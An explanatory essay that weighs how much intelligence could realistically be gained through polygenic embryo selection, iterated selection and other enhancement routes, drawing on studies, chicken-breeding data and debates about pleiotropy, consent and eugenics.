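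Genetic scores predict education much less well once the parents' genes are taken into account. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues published a score, based on about three million people, that explained 12 to 16 per cent of the differences in how long people stayed in education. When they accounted for the parents' genes, the association between the score and education fell by about half. The share of differences explained depends on the square of the association, so it fell to about a quarter of its earlier value.

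The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the within-family accuracy of 2022 scores at 3.3 per cent for education and 4.9 per cent for IQ. By the formula above, the IQ figure gives about 3.6 points for the best of ten embryos, hardly more than in 2019. The post estimates that even the best possible score of this kind would give about 6 points. Karavani and colleagues estimated about 7 points for a score based on ten million people. Even *How to Make Superbabies*, which advocates going far beyond embryo selection, gives 6 points for ten embryos and only 11.5 for two hundred.

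Companies now sell tests that rank embryos by polygenic score, and they publish their own estimates of the benefits. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that these companies need to test their scores on siblings, but it takes their claims at face value when it compares their figures. The figures are weak evidence until other researchers test the scores on families the companies didn't choose. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from models, not from children born after screening. A gain of 3 or 4 points is therefore a reasonable estimate for a couple with ten healthy embryos, and most couples have fewer.

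### Several rounds before a birth

Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger gains from repeating the selection. *Iterated embryo selection* describes the process:

1. Test a group of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough, then implant an embryo.

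Each round of embryo selection might take six months or less, so ten rounds could fit into five years. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add up to 130 IQ points, if the score used to choose embryos captured all the additive genetic differences.

The second step is the main technical obstacle. In 2016 Japanese researchers turned mouse skin cells into eggs that produced healthy pups, although few of the embryos survived. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs, made the eggs discard about half the chromosomes and then fertilised them. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed to the stage at which a clinic might implant them, and all of these had abnormal chromosomes.

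Even if the step worked, the score would become less reliable with each round. Most of the variants in a score are markers that predict intelligence only because people tend to inherit them along with nearby variants that affect the brain. Each new mixing of chromosomes separates some of these pairs. Livestock breeders deal with this by measuring new animals and updating the score, but in iterated selection nobody grows up between rounds, so researchers would have nobody to measure. They could complete ten rounds and discover 20 years later that the score had stopped predicting intelligence after the fourth.

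### Routes to much larger gains

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates research on human enhancement, compares ways to greatly increase human intelligence in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He wants to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He believes advanced AI will destroy humanity's future unless people solve philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in time. His summary table consists of what he calls "made-up numbers", so his reasons are more useful than his estimates.

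| Route | What researchers have shown | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or editing cells, then growing a baby from them | Scores predict a small part of the differences in IQ | That such a cell would develop normally, and that gains of 50 points are possible |
| Editing genes in adult brains | Doctors can edit some cells in living adults, such as liver cells | That editors could safely reach enough brain cells, and that changing them in adulthood would help |
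| Linking brain areas, or two people's brains, with implants | Implants let some paralysed people control a computer or robot arm | That extra connections would improve reasoning |
| Transplanting nerve cells | Small transplants as experimental treatments for brain disease | That 100 million more cells would connect usefully |
| Drugs that restore childlike learning | Very little | That a few signals control this kind of learning, and that adult brains can still respond |
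| Simulating a brain on a computer | Models of what nerve cells do in under a second | Models of the slower changes that thinking and learning need |
| Better tools, methods and institutions | Writing, mathematical proof and search engines all help | That they could make anyone a far better original thinker |

Benson-Tilsen thinks the first route will work and doubts that most of the others will be enough. He says current implants, for example, provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major improvement in thinking would probably need more than a million, and today's electrodes kill more nerve cells than they record. A link between two people might need fewer connections, but it isn't clear that sharing signals would help them solve harder problems than talking does.

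His estimate for the first route starts from a score that explains 12 per cent of the differences in IQ, which gives an accuracy of about a third. Raising an embryo's score by ten standard deviations would then raise its expected IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. But the 12 per cent figure wasn't measured within families. If the score explained 5 per cent of the differences within families, the same calculation would give about 34 points. The calculation also assumes that the score works equally well at levels nobody has reached. We would expect the highest score among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived to be about seven standard deviations above the average.

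Better scores can't solve what he calls the main bottleneck, which is that scientists don't fully know how to give a laboratory-grown cell the right chemical marks on its DNA. In eggs and sperm, these marks help control which genes are active in the embryo.

Gene editing would not require large numbers of embryos. *Embryo Editing* points out that a clinic could edit only the embryo it planned to implant, and that losing one embryo would matter less because the others could receive the same edits. But an editor has to change the variant that causes the difference, rather than a marker inherited with it, and researchers rarely know which variant that is. Each edit would also add very little. If one edit added 0.2 points, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of causing no damage, the chance that all 75 would be safe is 47 per cent.

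### What happened to chickens

Selection can take a trait far beyond its natural range. In a 2014 paper, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues compared modern meat chickens with two lines that breeders had stopped selecting in 1957 and 1978. All the birds received the same feed, so the differences in growth came mainly from their genes.

| Line | Weight at 56 days |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 grams |
| 1978 | 1,808 grams |
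| 2005 | 4,202 grams |

If the standard deviation of weight in the 1957 line was 15 per cent of the average, the modern birds were about 24 standard deviations above that average. Probably no chicken in 1957 came close to that size, although much of the increase came from new combinations of genetic variants that chickens already had.

Other parts of the body didn't keep up. Carl Schmidt and colleagues compared a modern line with one that breeders hadn't selected since the 1950s. At five weeks, breast muscle made up 18 per cent of the modern birds' weight and 9 per cent of the older line's, but the modern birds had smaller hearts for their size. Fast-growing chickens are prone to heart failure because the heart and lungs struggle to supply so much tissue with oxygen. Toby Knowles and colleagues examined 51,000 birds on British farms in 2008. At an average age of 40 days, more than a quarter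 had serious difficulty walking, and about 3 per cent could hardly walk at all.

Lighting and feed, as well as selection, affected how well the birds walked. Breeders can also select for health. A 2012 study by researchers at a breeding company reported that several leg defects had become less common over 25 years in lines the company selected for both growth and healthy legs. The company was reporting on its own birds, but the result is genetically plausible because the link between growth and leg defects was fairly weak. A breeder who measures the side effects can reduce them by accepting slower growth.

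The same tradeoff applies to embryo selection. If a couple gives equal weight to four unrelated traits, the expected gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone, so a 3-point gain in IQ becomes 1.5 points.

Chicken breeders wanted cheap meat from birds that would live for about six weeks, so it didn't matter to them if a bird's heart would fail at two years old. Parents, by contrast, want their children to live long and healthy lives, but they can select only against problems they know about.

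### Traits that move together

Many genes affect more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Selecting for one trait therefore changes others too. The size of this correlated response depends on the genetic correlation, which measures how far the genes that raise one trait also tend to raise the other.

According to Karavani and colleagues, genes for higher IQ tend to lower the risk of most psychiatric disorders but raise the risk of autism and anorexia. Suppose the genetic correlation between IQ and autism is 0.2, 1 per cent of people are autistic, and genes explain half of the differences in intelligence and 80 per cent of the differences in the tendency to autism. Selecting embryos for a gain of 3 IQ points would then raise the share of autistic children from 1 to about 1.1 per cent. A gain of 50 points would raise it to about 7 per cent, if the correlation stayed the same.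 For an equally common and heritable disorder with a correlation of −0.2, a gain of 50 points would reduce the share to less than 0.1 per cent.

This makes it hard to argue that modest selection harms health overall. *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) discusses the biologist PZ Myers's comparison of extreme intelligence to a race car, whose designers gain speed by giving up other qualities. According to the post, the argument is convincing in theory but probably wrong, because intelligence doesn't seem to come at the expense of height, health, attractiveness or social adjustment, and tends to go with several of them.

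That evidence comes from people within the normal range. Some of it may reflect mutation load, which selection can reduce only so far. Correlations between traits can also change as selection continues. A study of ordinary chickens in 1957 couldn't have shown what would happen to the hearts of birds more than four times as heavy, and nobody has studied people with an IQ of 200 because few, if any, exist.

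### Could the first enhanced generation do better?

In *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion to be about ultraintelligent people instead of machines. Another participant objected that even such a person couldn't become an expert in every field, because learning takes time. A third imagined a wasp that was far cleverer than all others but still couldn't build a simple computer.

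Embryo selection offers a more specific reason for doubt. A genetic score that explained 10 per cent more of the differences in intelligence would increase the gain by only 5 per cent, because the gain is proportional to the square root of the share explained. If a generation 3 IQ points more intelligent than its parents improved the score by that much, its own children would gain 3.15 points instead of 3. On Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, even a perfect score would add only 11.5 points when selecting the best of ten embryos. To go further, the new generation would need a different method, such as iterated embryo selection.

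A small rise in the average can still produce many more exceptional people. If every child gained 3 points, the share with an IQ above 145 would nearly double, from 1.35 to about 2.6 in a thousand. Some of these people might find that different method. But Gwern doubts that more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever use IVF for this purpose. If 10 per cent did, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 9 per cent.

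Progress would also be slow, because human generations last 20 to 30 years and a child born after selection today won't do much research before about 2050. Chicken breeders had roughly one generation a year between 1957 and 2005, and the same number of human generations would take well over a thousand years. Karavani and colleagues note that dairy breeders made much of their recent progress by shortening generations, since genetic tests let them judge a bull at birth. People can test human embryos even earlier, but the resulting children still have to grow up before they can have children of their own or improve the technique.

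Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* quotes Shai Carmi, one of Karavani's colleagues, as saying that larger gains in IQ might be possible in 20 years or so, as scientists learn more about genetic variants. If he is right, unenhanced researchers will have replaced today's screening method by the time the first children selected with it are old enough to work on it.

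Researchers would also have to check the results. To have a good chance of detecting a 3-point gain, a trial would need about 400 children born after selection and 400 born without it. Researchers could test the children's intelligence after ten or twenty years, but a higher risk of dementia might not appear for seventy. If each generation waited for that information before using the method again, its members would be too old to have children.

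### What people may try

The law already limits which of these methods people can use. Britain allows clinics to screen embryos only for serious diseases. The United States doesn't regulate which traits clinics may select for, so companies can offer polygenic tests there. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) reports that fertility clinics don't offer the tests as standard care and that professional societies consider them unready. Many countries ban implanting edited embryos. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018.

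A child can't consent to these methods, which is a common objection to them, but no child consents to its genes. Embryo selection also only chooses among children the parents could have had anyway. The objection is stronger against editing and iterated selection, which could create combinations of genes that no person has ever had, with risks the child would bear. Benson-Tilsen accepts that consent is a problem but replies that the same methods could make the child unusually healthy. That depends on the methods working as intended, which would first be tested on children.

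Another objection comes from the history of eugenics, when governments sterilised people they considered inferior. Defenders answer that parents would now choose freely. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents have a moral obligation to select the best child they can. In *A not so new eugenics*, Robert Sparrow replies that this reasoning leads to more extreme conclusions than its supporters admit, and to a world similar to the one the old eugenicists wanted. He argues that if one kind of child is best, everyone has a duty to have that kind, even if no government enforces it.

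Unequal access is also a concern, because IVF is expensive and most scores work best for people of European ancestry. Public funding could lower the price, and studies of other populations could improve the scores. *Problems with Using Polygenic Scores to Select Embryos* (Turley, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) warns about inequality and about customers who expect much more than the tests can deliver. A regulator could require companies to publish the expected gain between siblings before selling a test. Requiring long-term results would be harder, because children whose parents agreed to decades of follow-up can refuse to take part when they grow up.
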